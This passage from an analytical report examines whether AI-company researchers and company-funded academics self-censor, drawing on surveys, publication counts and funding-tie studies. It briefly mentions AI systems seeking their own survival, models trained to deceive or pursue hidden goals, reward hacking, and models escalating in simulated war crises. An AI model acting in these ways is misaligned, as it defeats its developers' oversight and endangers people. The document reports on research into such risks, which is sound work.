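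The gap between safety researchers and the others is too large to be due to chance, but selection probably explains much of it. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe have a strong reason to go into safety research. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, so they can't represent the safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Field suggests that some sceptics doubt the danger because they don't know the research. Participants familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, were somewhat less likely to think people overstate the risks. The research may have persuaded them, but people who were already worried may also have been more likely to read it.

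His survey included a small test of persuasion, in which participants read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. Three texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not discuss dangers from advanced AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. But a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for three years among colleagues, so persuasion could still be common at AI companies.

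### Whether academics are a fair comparison

A gap between companies and universities can also arise because academics are holding back. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that university researchers who raised the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that in academia, people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. If academics exaggerate their doubts to look rigorous, the 30 per cent in the worked example would be too high a starting point, and the example would overstate the silence at companies.

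By contrast, researchers at frontier developers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged discussion of the dangers. This suggests that they could discuss the dangers fairly freely at work, but it doesn't show whether they could publicly criticise a product launch. They also tended to say that their colleagues shared their views. They may have been right, but they would probably have said the same if colleagues who disagreed had kept quiet.

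Field and colleagues interviewed seven current frontier-company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path to AI that could automate AI research, and four former ones, who had mixed views. The former staff may have felt freer to express doubts, changed their minds after leaving, or left because they were already less convinced. Four people are too few to show that the difference is real. The sample was also far from random, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part.

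### Finding out what staff thought before they joined

Researchers' views before joining an AI company are the hardest data to find in existing research, but academics could collect them without any company's help. They could survey 1,000 doctoral students in machine learning shortly before graduation and ask whether AI companies test their models properly. Suppose 200 of them work at frontier developers three years later. The original survey would show how common the critical view was among all 1,000 students and among the 200 who joined. The academics could then survey the 200 again in confidence and compare their new answers with anything they had said publicly.

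If 15 per cent of the 200 had been critics as students, compared with 30 per cent of the whole group, selection would be the main explanation. If 30 per cent of the 200 had been critics as students but only 15 per cent still were, the main explanation would be persuasion. With 200 people, each figure would have a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, so the study could identify one dominant process but could not reliably rank three effects of 4, 5 and 6 points.

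### When pay changes beliefs

Such a study would still count a researcher as persuaded if she had changed her mind because she wanted her company to be right. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people search for and judge evidence in ways that favor the conclusion they want. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can believe what they want only if they find reasons that seem objective to them. A researcher with valuable shares in a company that does a lot of safety work could easily find such reasons to trust it.

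In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez gave students a paper strip that supposedly tested saliva for an enzyme. The strip never changed colour. Students who thought this was bad news about their health took longer to accept the result than those who thought it was good news, and were more likely to repeat the test.

A company researcher could do the same with a safety test. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in half of all runs. If she accepts every pass but repeats every failure once and keeps the second result, she will record failures only 25 per cent of the time. She might sincerely tell an anonymous survey that the model is fairly safe.

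Motivated reasoning is therefore a mixed case. Pay influences what the public hears, as it does when a critic keeps quiet to protect her shares, but it works by changing the researcher's belief. While she is employed, the results would match those for persuasion in the table. After she leaves, her old doubts might return, particularly if she has sold her shares. The companies' incentives may add to the effect. Some sceptics told Field and colleagues that frontier developers depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Staff who often hear such claims, and own shares whose value depends on them, may come to believe them.

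Forecasts could help to distinguish motivated reasoning from persuasion by good evidence. Suppose an outside group plans 20 independent safety tests of a company's next model and 20 of a rival's, and asks the company's staff in confidence how likely each model is to pass. On average, they give their own model a 90 per cent chance on each test and the rival's a 70 per cent chance. Both models then pass 14 tests. The staff were right about the rival's model but too optimistic about their own, although they knew far more about it. A model with a true 90 per cent chance on each test would pass 14 or fewer of the 20 only about once in 90 attempts, so wishful thinking would explain the staff's forecast better than inside knowledge.

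Academics who have built a reputation on criticising AI companies should make the same forecasts, since they may also want to be proved right. If they had given both models a 40 per cent chance on each test, their forecasts would have been less accurate than the staff's.

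## Safety and ethics questions that receive little study

If company researchers avoid critical research out of fear, the questions most awkward for their employers should be among the least studied. Several groups have counted papers to find which questions AI companies neglect. They found gaps, but researchers can neglect a question for many reasons besides fear.

### Technical safety papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, so a paper on job losses or copyright would not have qualified. They put each paper in one of 11 categories.

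| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving the human feedback used to train models | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside a model (interpretability) | 19 |
| Making models reliable in unusual situations or under attack | 10 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Alternatives to current methods that would be safer by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
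| Models deliberately built to misbehave, for study ("model organisms") | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be working against its developer | 0 |

Research on interacting systems is less neglected than the count of zero implies. DeepMind had published research on how AI systems cooperate, but the search missed it, in some cases because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the search keywords.

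For each category of research, Delaney and colleagues asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback can do all three, because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to produce offensive or illegal answers. Research on model organisms offers a company much less, and a study of a model trained to deceive people could alarm the public, give lawmakers a reason to regulate, and help someone suing the company to show that it knew of a danger. Researchers could work this out without a manager telling them, so some may have avoided the subject to stay out of trouble. But Delaney and colleagues inferred the incentives from the nature of the work and gave no example of anyone avoiding the subject out of fear.

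Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to become much more interested in model organisms, interacting systems or safety by design. They said Anthropic might be an exception on model organisms because its researchers had pioneered them, and this proved correct. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it.

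*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and identified 2,328 safety papers. Three-quarters of them date from 2025 and 2026, after the period that Delaney and colleagues reviewed. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, while 45 dealt with interacting systems, nine with control and five with model organisms. Google DeepMind staff appear on only 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, so researchers elsewhere also published little at these conferences on interacting systems, control and model organisms. The count excludes reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears.

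### Harms after release

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at a wider range of harms. They compared generative AI papers that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. After dividing credit for joint papers, they counted 1,527 from the companies and 3,578 from the universities.

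The companies' safety research concentrated on training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues looked for work on harms that arise once models are in use by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "misinformation", "hospital" and "addictive". Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. The table gives the number of papers in each area and, in brackets, their share of the group's total.

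| Area | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Accuracy | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Effects on behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Companies devoted a much smaller share of their papers to medicine and misinformation than universities did. If they had matched the universities' share on misinformation, they would have published about 23 papers on it instead of 8. That difference of 15 papers is spread over five companies and five years, so decisions by a few teams could account for it.

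The same calculation for research on effects on behaviour, including persuasion and addiction, gives a shortfall of less than one paper. Fear of an AI company can't easily explain a gap that is just as large at universities, unless companies also influence what academics study, for example by funding them.

Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to data on how people use AI, and evidence that these questions are neglected supports their case. Their keyword search also has limits. It counted papers on "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it, as research on behaviour. It could miss a study of people who grow attached to a chatbot if the abstract lacked a word like "addictive".

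### What researchers worry about

Asking researchers what concerns them is one way to judge whether companies are neglecting important questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a University College London survey sent to 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers. The results came out in March 2026, but the responses date from June and July 2024. Because 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, the survey is mainly evidence of what academics think.

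A total of 3,718 respondents answered a question about what single thing most worried them about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10), misinformation (9) and the effect on jobs (7). Only 3 per cent named existential risks such as human extinction. Karanam, who did most of the coding, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure was about the same in universities and industry. Some of the other 97 per cent may also have worried about these risks, because each person could name only one main worry. Another 4 per cent named keeping AI under control or in line with human values, which overlaps with extinction risk.

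Companies do study the most common worry, malicious use, by testing whether their models would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Misinformation receives less study. It was named by 9 per cent of respondents, but only 0.5 per cent of the company papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample dealt with it. These percentages measure different things, though, and someone who worries about misinformation may think that social media companies should deal with it while AI companies work on something else.

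The differences between sectors are more useful for explaining gaps in research. Respondents at companies were slightly more likely than others to name jobs as their main worry (9 per cent against 7), so if companies published little on job losses, lack of concern would be a weak explanation. About 2 per cent of university respondents named the environment, but almost nobody at companies did. If company researchers rarely study AI's environmental harm, some may think it matters less than other problems.

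A majority of all respondents thought that the technology industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research.

### Seven areas that critics name

**Job losses.** The main complaint comes from Wired's sources, who said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish negative economic findings. But OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2023 study estimating that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent of American workers, and since February 2025 Anthropic has published data on the kinds of work people use Claude for. Neither measures how many people have lost work, so a company could publish a lot of research like this and still hold back a study of layoffs.

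**Emotional dependence on chatbots.** Strauss and colleagues found no papers in their sample on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences and found two papers on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, ten were about mental health or users' ability to think.

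OpenAI has published some research that is unflattering to its main product. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, although this doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause. In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. By then the parents of a teenager who had killed himself were suing the company, which may have given it a reason to show that it was studying the problem.

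**Persuasion.** Strauss and colleagues complain that companies acknowledge the risk of persuasive AI in the documents they release with new models but do not add safeguards to match. Companies have studied the risk. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that its best model wrote arguments about as persuasive as people's, and Google DeepMind researchers published an analysis of how persuasive AI could cause harm. OpenAI also tested its models for persuasion, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list of severe risks that its safety framework tracks, saying it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as its rules for users. OpenAI may have sincerely decided that other dangers were more serious.

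**Military use.** Andreas Kirsch claimed that Google DeepMind staff were scared to talk about AI and warfare. But he and Sofia Liguori objected to the company's contracts, and neither seems to have named a study that the company failed to do. The closest company research mostly concerns misuse by the public. In 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the US government's nuclear security agency on a tool to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Outside researchers have studied how models might behave in a war. In one 2024 study, five models put in charge of countries in simulated crises all tended to escalate. But outsiders can't test a classified military system, and employees who can would not be allowed to publish the results, even if they were willing to.

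Strauss and colleagues found only five papers on copyright, although they counted nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers. Google's authors had removed a discussion of copyright from their paper on leaked training data during company review. In 2023, however, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities showed that they could extract more than 10,000 memorised passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200. That paper concerned a rival's product, and Google's lawyers might have objected more to a similar paper on Gemini.

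Company researchers seem to have some concern about the use of creators' work to train AI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 43 per cent of industry researchers thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their work, compared with 47 per cent of university researchers.

Critics have complained about AI's environmental cost at least since the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. In August 2025 Google published a detailed estimate that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what a television uses in nine seconds. Some outside experts objected that the paper's water estimate left out the water that power stations use. The paper is evidence that Google's staff are allowed to study the subject, but its result was flattering. An unflattering study that Google had approved would be better evidence that they are free to publish.

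About 4 per cent of respondents to the University College London survey named **concentration of power** as their main worry. The companies have written rules about it. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But one of the most detailed studies of how a small group could use AI to take over a country came from a nonprofit, Forethought, in 2025. Company researchers might well be reluctant to write such a study because they would have to consider their own bosses as possible culprits. They might also leave it alone because they think a historian of coups would do it better.

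### What could explain a gap

Fear is one of at least six explanations for a lack of company research on a topic. Each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Low commercial value | Companies publish more when a law or lawsuit makes the topic costly to ignore |
| Universities are better placed | Universities publish much more, and do not need company data |
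| Secrecy | The company has finished studies that it has not published |
| Lack of method | Universities publish little too, and both publish more once somebody finds a way to measure the problem |
| Honest judgement | Researchers rank the topic low in a confidential survey |
| Fear | Researchers rank the topic high but drop their proposals because they expect trouble |

OpenAI published figures on emotional attachment in October 2025, two months after the lawsuit, and this timing fits the commercial explanation. But lawsuits can also discourage research, which may be why companies publish so little on copyright.

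Universities may be better placed to study misinformation, because academics can examine what people post online without an AI company's help. The division of labour between academic fields can also make a topic look more neglected than it is. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers and found that only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78 per cent of AI ethics papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their keywords and found that only 9.5 per cent used terms from both fields. Someone who counted only safety papers would therefore think researchers had neglected racial bias, although ethics researchers have studied it for years. Silva and Oduro argue, however, that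 governments and companies increasingly treat the safety field's priorities as the ones that matter.

Companies can have good reasons to keep safety research secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a defence against misuse may help people defeat it, and that competitors can use some safety research to improve their products. But Finke writes in *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind seemed to find it harder than those elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish. If the company refused permission, that was suppression, but the remark is second-hand and concerns an unknown number of people.

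Research on emotional dependence may be scarce because researchers lack a method for studying it. A researcher can spot a racist answer by reading it, but dependence may develop over hundreds of conversations, each of which looks harmless. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest this as one of five reasons why researchers overlook such harms, though they say that their list rests largely on their own perception. They also suspect that academics follow the industry's lead. Or academics may know how to study dependence but lack the conversation records they need. The shortage of university research is therefore good evidence of a missing method only if academics have adequate data and choose their topics independently of companies.

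Researchers' honest judgement about what matters could explain much of the neglect of these questions at frontier developers. Strauss and colleagues partly attribute companies' priorities to the view that future catastrophes matter more than present harms. A researcher who sincerely holds that view will choose to study deceptive models over copyright, regardless of what her employer would allow.

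An investigator could test for fear by comparing two questions that need similar data and methods but could lead to very different headlines. Suppose she asks a company's economists in confidence which studies they would most like to do if nobody could penalise or obstruct them. Twenty choose to study the time that AI saves workers, and 20 choose the jobs it eliminates. Over the next year, 15 of the first group propose their study, but only four of the second do. A lack of suitable methods is unlikely to explain the difference, and so is an honest judgement that job losses are not worth studying, because both groups wanted to do their research. The 16 who proposed nothing on job losses might still have expected managers to spend the budget on something more profitable. She would need to ask them whether they had feared wasting time on a proposal that would be refused or damaging their careers.

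### Why counting papers is not enough

If a company has published nothing on whether its chatbot makes people lonely, the lack of papers doesn't show why. Its reviewers may have blocked papers on the subject, researchers may have dropped the idea out of fear, the product team may be using unpublished studies, or nobody may have thought of the question.

A higher count of publications would not rule out self-censorship. It would include Google's softened paper on recommendation systems, for example, without showing that it had been changed. A count also gives the same weight to a trial with 1,000 people as to a short essay.

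Even simple counts are easy to get wrong. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version because a fault in their code had excluded relevant papers. Finke counted publications on the three companies' websites and concluded that the share about safety had fallen at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that Anthropic published many of its safety posts only on a separate site, which Finke had not searched.

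Companies could make the counts much more informative by reporting how many studies on each topic their researchers proposed, finished, submitted for review and published. If researchers finished and submitted ten studies of loneliness but only two were published, outsiders should ask the reviewers why. If the researchers submitted only two of the ten, outsiders should ask the researchers. If nobody proposed a study, only a confidential survey could show whether anyone had wanted to.

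## University researchers with company posts or funding

Universities could study the questions that companies neglect, and tenured professors have little reason to fear dismissal because a university can rarely end their posts. But many academics who study AI depend on AI companies for support such as a second salary, a grant or access to a model. A professor who drops a critical paper to protect her grant from a company is censoring herself, even though the company neither employs her nor reviews her work.

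### What an academic could lose

| Tie | What she could lose by publishing criticism | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Joint appointment | Company salary, unvested equity and access to internal systems | Her manager at the company |
| Grant | Renewal, and the staff the grant pays for | The company's grants committee |
| Student fellowship | Her student's income | The company's fellowship committee |
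| Computing credits | The means to run large experiments | The company's cloud or research team |
| Data or model access | The material for her next study | The team that runs the service |
| Prospect of a job | An offer she has not yet received | Recruiters and future colleagues |

A joint appointment gives the company the most power, because the academic may have to sign the same contracts and submit to the same review as any other employee. A grant gives the company less power because it can seldom recover money it has already paid, so the main threat is that it won't renew the grant.

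Tenure protects a professor's salary but not her students' funding. If a company pays for two of her five doctoral students and she annoys it, she keeps her job, but those two may need new funding partway through their degrees. She might drop a paper for their sake without telling them. The sums can be large; in 2023 OpenAI offered graduate students one-year fellowships worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

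A company can withdraw access to its data much faster than it can withdraw a grant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe social-media researchers who use a platform's official data service and also "scrape" the platform, or copy its public pages automatically. They could lose the official service if they publish a study based on scraped data. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers, and said their tool broke its privacy rules.

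Academics who test AI models have similar worries. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported that some researchers feared a company would suspend their accounts or sue them for testing its models or publishing the results. Companies' terms of use are meant to prevent misuse, but they can also deter research, because a researcher who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask the same questions as a criminal.

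The prospect of a company job is the hardest of these ties to observe, because nobody records the offers a company decides not to make. It probably affects students and junior researchers most, since Jurowetzki and colleagues found that academics who moved to companies tended to do so early in their careers.

### Two jobs at once

Some academics declare their company posts. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, listed both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind on *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a study of disagreements between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Readers can take the Google DeepMind post into account, though the listing doesn't show whether it affected the study.

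*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a 2024 article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 signatories had company positions. One was Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research and a professor at McGill University. Others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together AI. The article called for policy based on scientific evidence, and a lawmaker might reasonably have read it differently had she known that some signatories could lose money from regulation. But the missing disclosures don't show that anyone softened the article, and the five may have fully agreed with it.

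Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest case of a researcher whose dual post limited what he said. He divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for ten years, and he described feeling restrained at Google. His university post evidently did not free him from that restraint.

Boaz Barak, the Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, has shown more independence in public. In July 2025 he criticised a rival company, xAI, writing on X that its handling of safety for its Grok chatbot was "completely irresponsible". That October he took the harder step of commenting on his own employer's product, Sora, a new app for sharing AI-generated videos. He wrote that he was both worried and excited, and that it was too early for OpenAI to congratulate itself on avoiding the pitfalls of other social media apps. OpenAI does not appear to have punished him.

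Barak's comment was mild, and his posts can't show whether he held anything back. Still, he could return to Harvard full-time if OpenAI dismissed him, so his loss from a penalty (*L* in the decision model) is smaller than that of a colleague with no other job. A professor with a dual post may therefore speak less freely than she would with only a university job, but more freely than with only a company job.

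### How common the ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, counted company ties among all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at four leading universities: MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also looked for past company jobs, including internships, and for company funding during the professors' training. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if she had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

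| Group | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All professors whose ties were known | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| All professors, counting unknowns as untied | 77 of 267 (29%) | 125 of 267 (47%) |
| AI ethics professors whose ties were known | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| AI ethics professors, counting unknowns as untied | 19 of 49 (39%) | 32 of 49 (65%) |

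The 97 per cent figure depends on leaving out 16 professors whose websites gave too little information. If none of the 16 had received direct funding, the share of AI ethics professors with such funding would be 39 per cent, and if all had, it would be 71 per cent. With only 33 people in the sample, the difference between the 58 per cent for AI ethics professors and the 52 per cent for all professors is too small to show that companies singled out people who study ethics.

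The figures cover whole careers, so they include professors who no longer had company funding or a company post to lose. Someone who spent a summer at IBM in 1998, for example, counts as having a tie. Estimating how many professors might hold back today would require counting current grants, current posts and pending applications. No similar count of AI safety or ethics faculty appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

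Newer studies count papers instead of professors and find lower figures. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) found that 10 per cent of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged company funding, while 51 per cent acknowledged public or non-profit funding. A majority of professors could still have had company money at some time, since a professor with one company grant may write most of her papers without it. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 natural language processing papers. Almost 28 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 more than a third did. Only 2.7 per cent came entirely from company authors, so most papers with a company affiliation had both company and academic authors, or authors who held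 both posts.

Public records probably miss many ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. It found such ties for 49 per cent of the articles, but readers could have identified only 20 per cent from the articles themselves. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie.

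Only 21 per cent of individual authors had a company tie, but the share of articles with a tie can be higher because one author is enough to give an article a tie. If each author independently had a 21 per cent chance of a tie, an article with three authors would have a 1 − 0.79³, or 51 per cent, chance of at least one. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

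Of 80 academics who had edited these articles, 34 per cent also had company ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded the editors, so the figures for authors are probably too low. An academic may worry about a company that has never paid her, because her next editor or referee may depend on it. The count does not show that any editor rejected a paper because of such ties.

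Moving from a university to a company is less common than having received company funding. Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 60,701 AI researchers who had been publishing for at least five years. About 89 per cent had only worked outside industry, 3 per cent had only worked at companies, and 8 per cent had moved from a university to a company. Of the job changes by researchers at the five top-ranked institutions, 25 per cent were moves into industry. Gnewuch and colleagues misreport this as a quarter of all AI researchers at those institutions, which would make such moves look far more common.

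The 8 per cent figure also leaves out most people who hold both university and company posts. Jurowetzki and colleagues assigned each researcher one employer per year, the one named on most of their papers, so a professor who worked one day a week at a company would usually count as an academic.

### Whether ties go with friendlier findings

Widespread company ties would matter less if researchers with and without them reached the same conclusions. Drug research shows how to test this, because many trials are designed to answer the same question, whether a drug works. In a 2017 study in the *BMJ*, which Bosten and Kleinberg cite, Ahn and colleagues compared 195 drug trials. Results were positive in 103 of the 132 trials (78 per cent) whose lead researcher had financial ties to the drug's manufacturer, and in 33 of the 63 (52 per cent) whose lead researcher had none. The difference remained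 after Ahn and colleagues accounted for who had paid for the trial.

Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety. Researchers would need a large set of studies of the same question on the same models, such as whether a safeguard stops people from obtaining instructions for a weapon. Readers who did not know the authors' names could then score each result as good or bad for the company. Comparing all AI papers would not work, because papers on topics such as faster training do not produce results that could be bad for a company.

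The social-media preprint comes closer, but it compares topics rather than results. Company ties were unusually common in articles on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in articles on how the platforms themselves shape what spreads. Research on why people share misinformation directs attention to users, while research on platforms directs it to the product, so this pattern would suit the companies. It doesn't show that authors with ties found less harm than authors without ties when both studied the same thing. In the other three areas, including mental health, ties were about as common as in the whole sample.

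### Whether ties make researchers hold back

Even a clear difference in findings would not show that anyone was afraid, because a company can change a field by choosing whom to fund. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". For example, 100 academics might each publish two papers a year, with half of them blaming a platform's users for misinformation and half blaming its design. If the company gives grants to 20 of those who blame users, and the money lets each of them publish four papers a year instead of two, the first group will publish 140 papers a year and the second 100. The first group's share will have risen from 50 to 58 per cent without anyone changing their mind or withholding anything.

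The direct evidence of holding back is a few people's statements. Hinton described his own restraint, and Longpre and colleagues reported fears about losing accounts. A participant quoted in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of the main conference on fairness in AI, said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". The participant was talking about company research and gave no example of an academic who had dropped a question.

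The Vector Institute in Toronto got about a third of its money from industry, and its faculty included a Google vice-president. Abdalla and Abdalla write that it stayed largely quiet about ethical problems caused by its funders, but they concede that the funding may not be the reason. An institute's members might also stay quiet because they prefer mathematics to public controversy.

A better test would follow the same people over time. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each academic who moved to a company with a similar one who stayed, and found that those who moved rose about 5 percentage points in the citation rankings relative to their matches. Investigators could use the same method to measure criticism instead of citations. But people who are about to join a company may already have come to like it, and matching on past papers would not reveal that.

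Studying grant competitions would avoid much of this problem. Suppose a company ranks 200 applicants and funds the top 100. Those ranked 81 to 100 should be much like those ranked 101 to 120, except for the funding. If the unfunded 20 publish 30 papers critical of the company over the next three years and the funded 20 publish only 15, the grant probably caused the difference. The funded group might have been busy with the work the company paid for, so the investigator would also have to ask both groups in confidence whether they had dropped a critical paper and why. Companies would also have to agree to share their rankings.

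### The case for accepting company support

Academics have a strong reason to accept these ties because much of the work needs systems that universities can't build. Abdalla and Abdalla want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent, but they acknowledge that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want a complete separation either. If a professor refuses a company's data on principle, the public may end up with only the company's own study.

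Company money may also help academics do better research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding published more. But companies may have chosen professors who were already productive, so the funding may not be the cause.

Some researchers with company ties are also strong critics. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who wrote the social-media preprint with two others, belong to a centre at the University of Washington that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, one of the companies they studied. Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google and received some of his funding from the Vector Institute, which he criticises in his paper. All three declared these ties. Their cases show that company support does not always silence critics, but any critics it did silence would not have written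 critical papers in which to declare their ties.

The blog essay *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* accepts that philosophers with ties to AI companies have a conflict of interest but argues that it is insignificant. The vast majority of work in AI ethics is negative, so if companies are trying to buy philosophers' approval, they are getting little for their money. The essay's author is a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and reports having taken no industry funding. But the average tone of a field doesn't show how its funded members behave. If 90 of 100 papers are negative and the ten favourable ones all come from the ten authors with company grants, the grants could still have a large effect even though the field is overwhelmingly critical.

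Institutions can also refuse money when a conflict becomes too obvious. Google sponsored FAccT, the fairness conference, in each of its first three years. The organisers suspended the sponsorship in March 2021, after Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell. A large conference with several sponsors could do this more easily than a professor whose only computing credits came from Google.

A professor would be safer if no single company could decide whether her work continued. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that companies might give money to national funding bodies or whole departments instead of individual researchers. If five companies paid equally into a fund and independent scientists awarded the grants, a company that disliked one of her papers could withdraw its fifth of the money but could not cancel her grant. The fund could also buy computing time, but it could not supply a company's internal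 data or unreleased models, so the company could still cut off her access to those.
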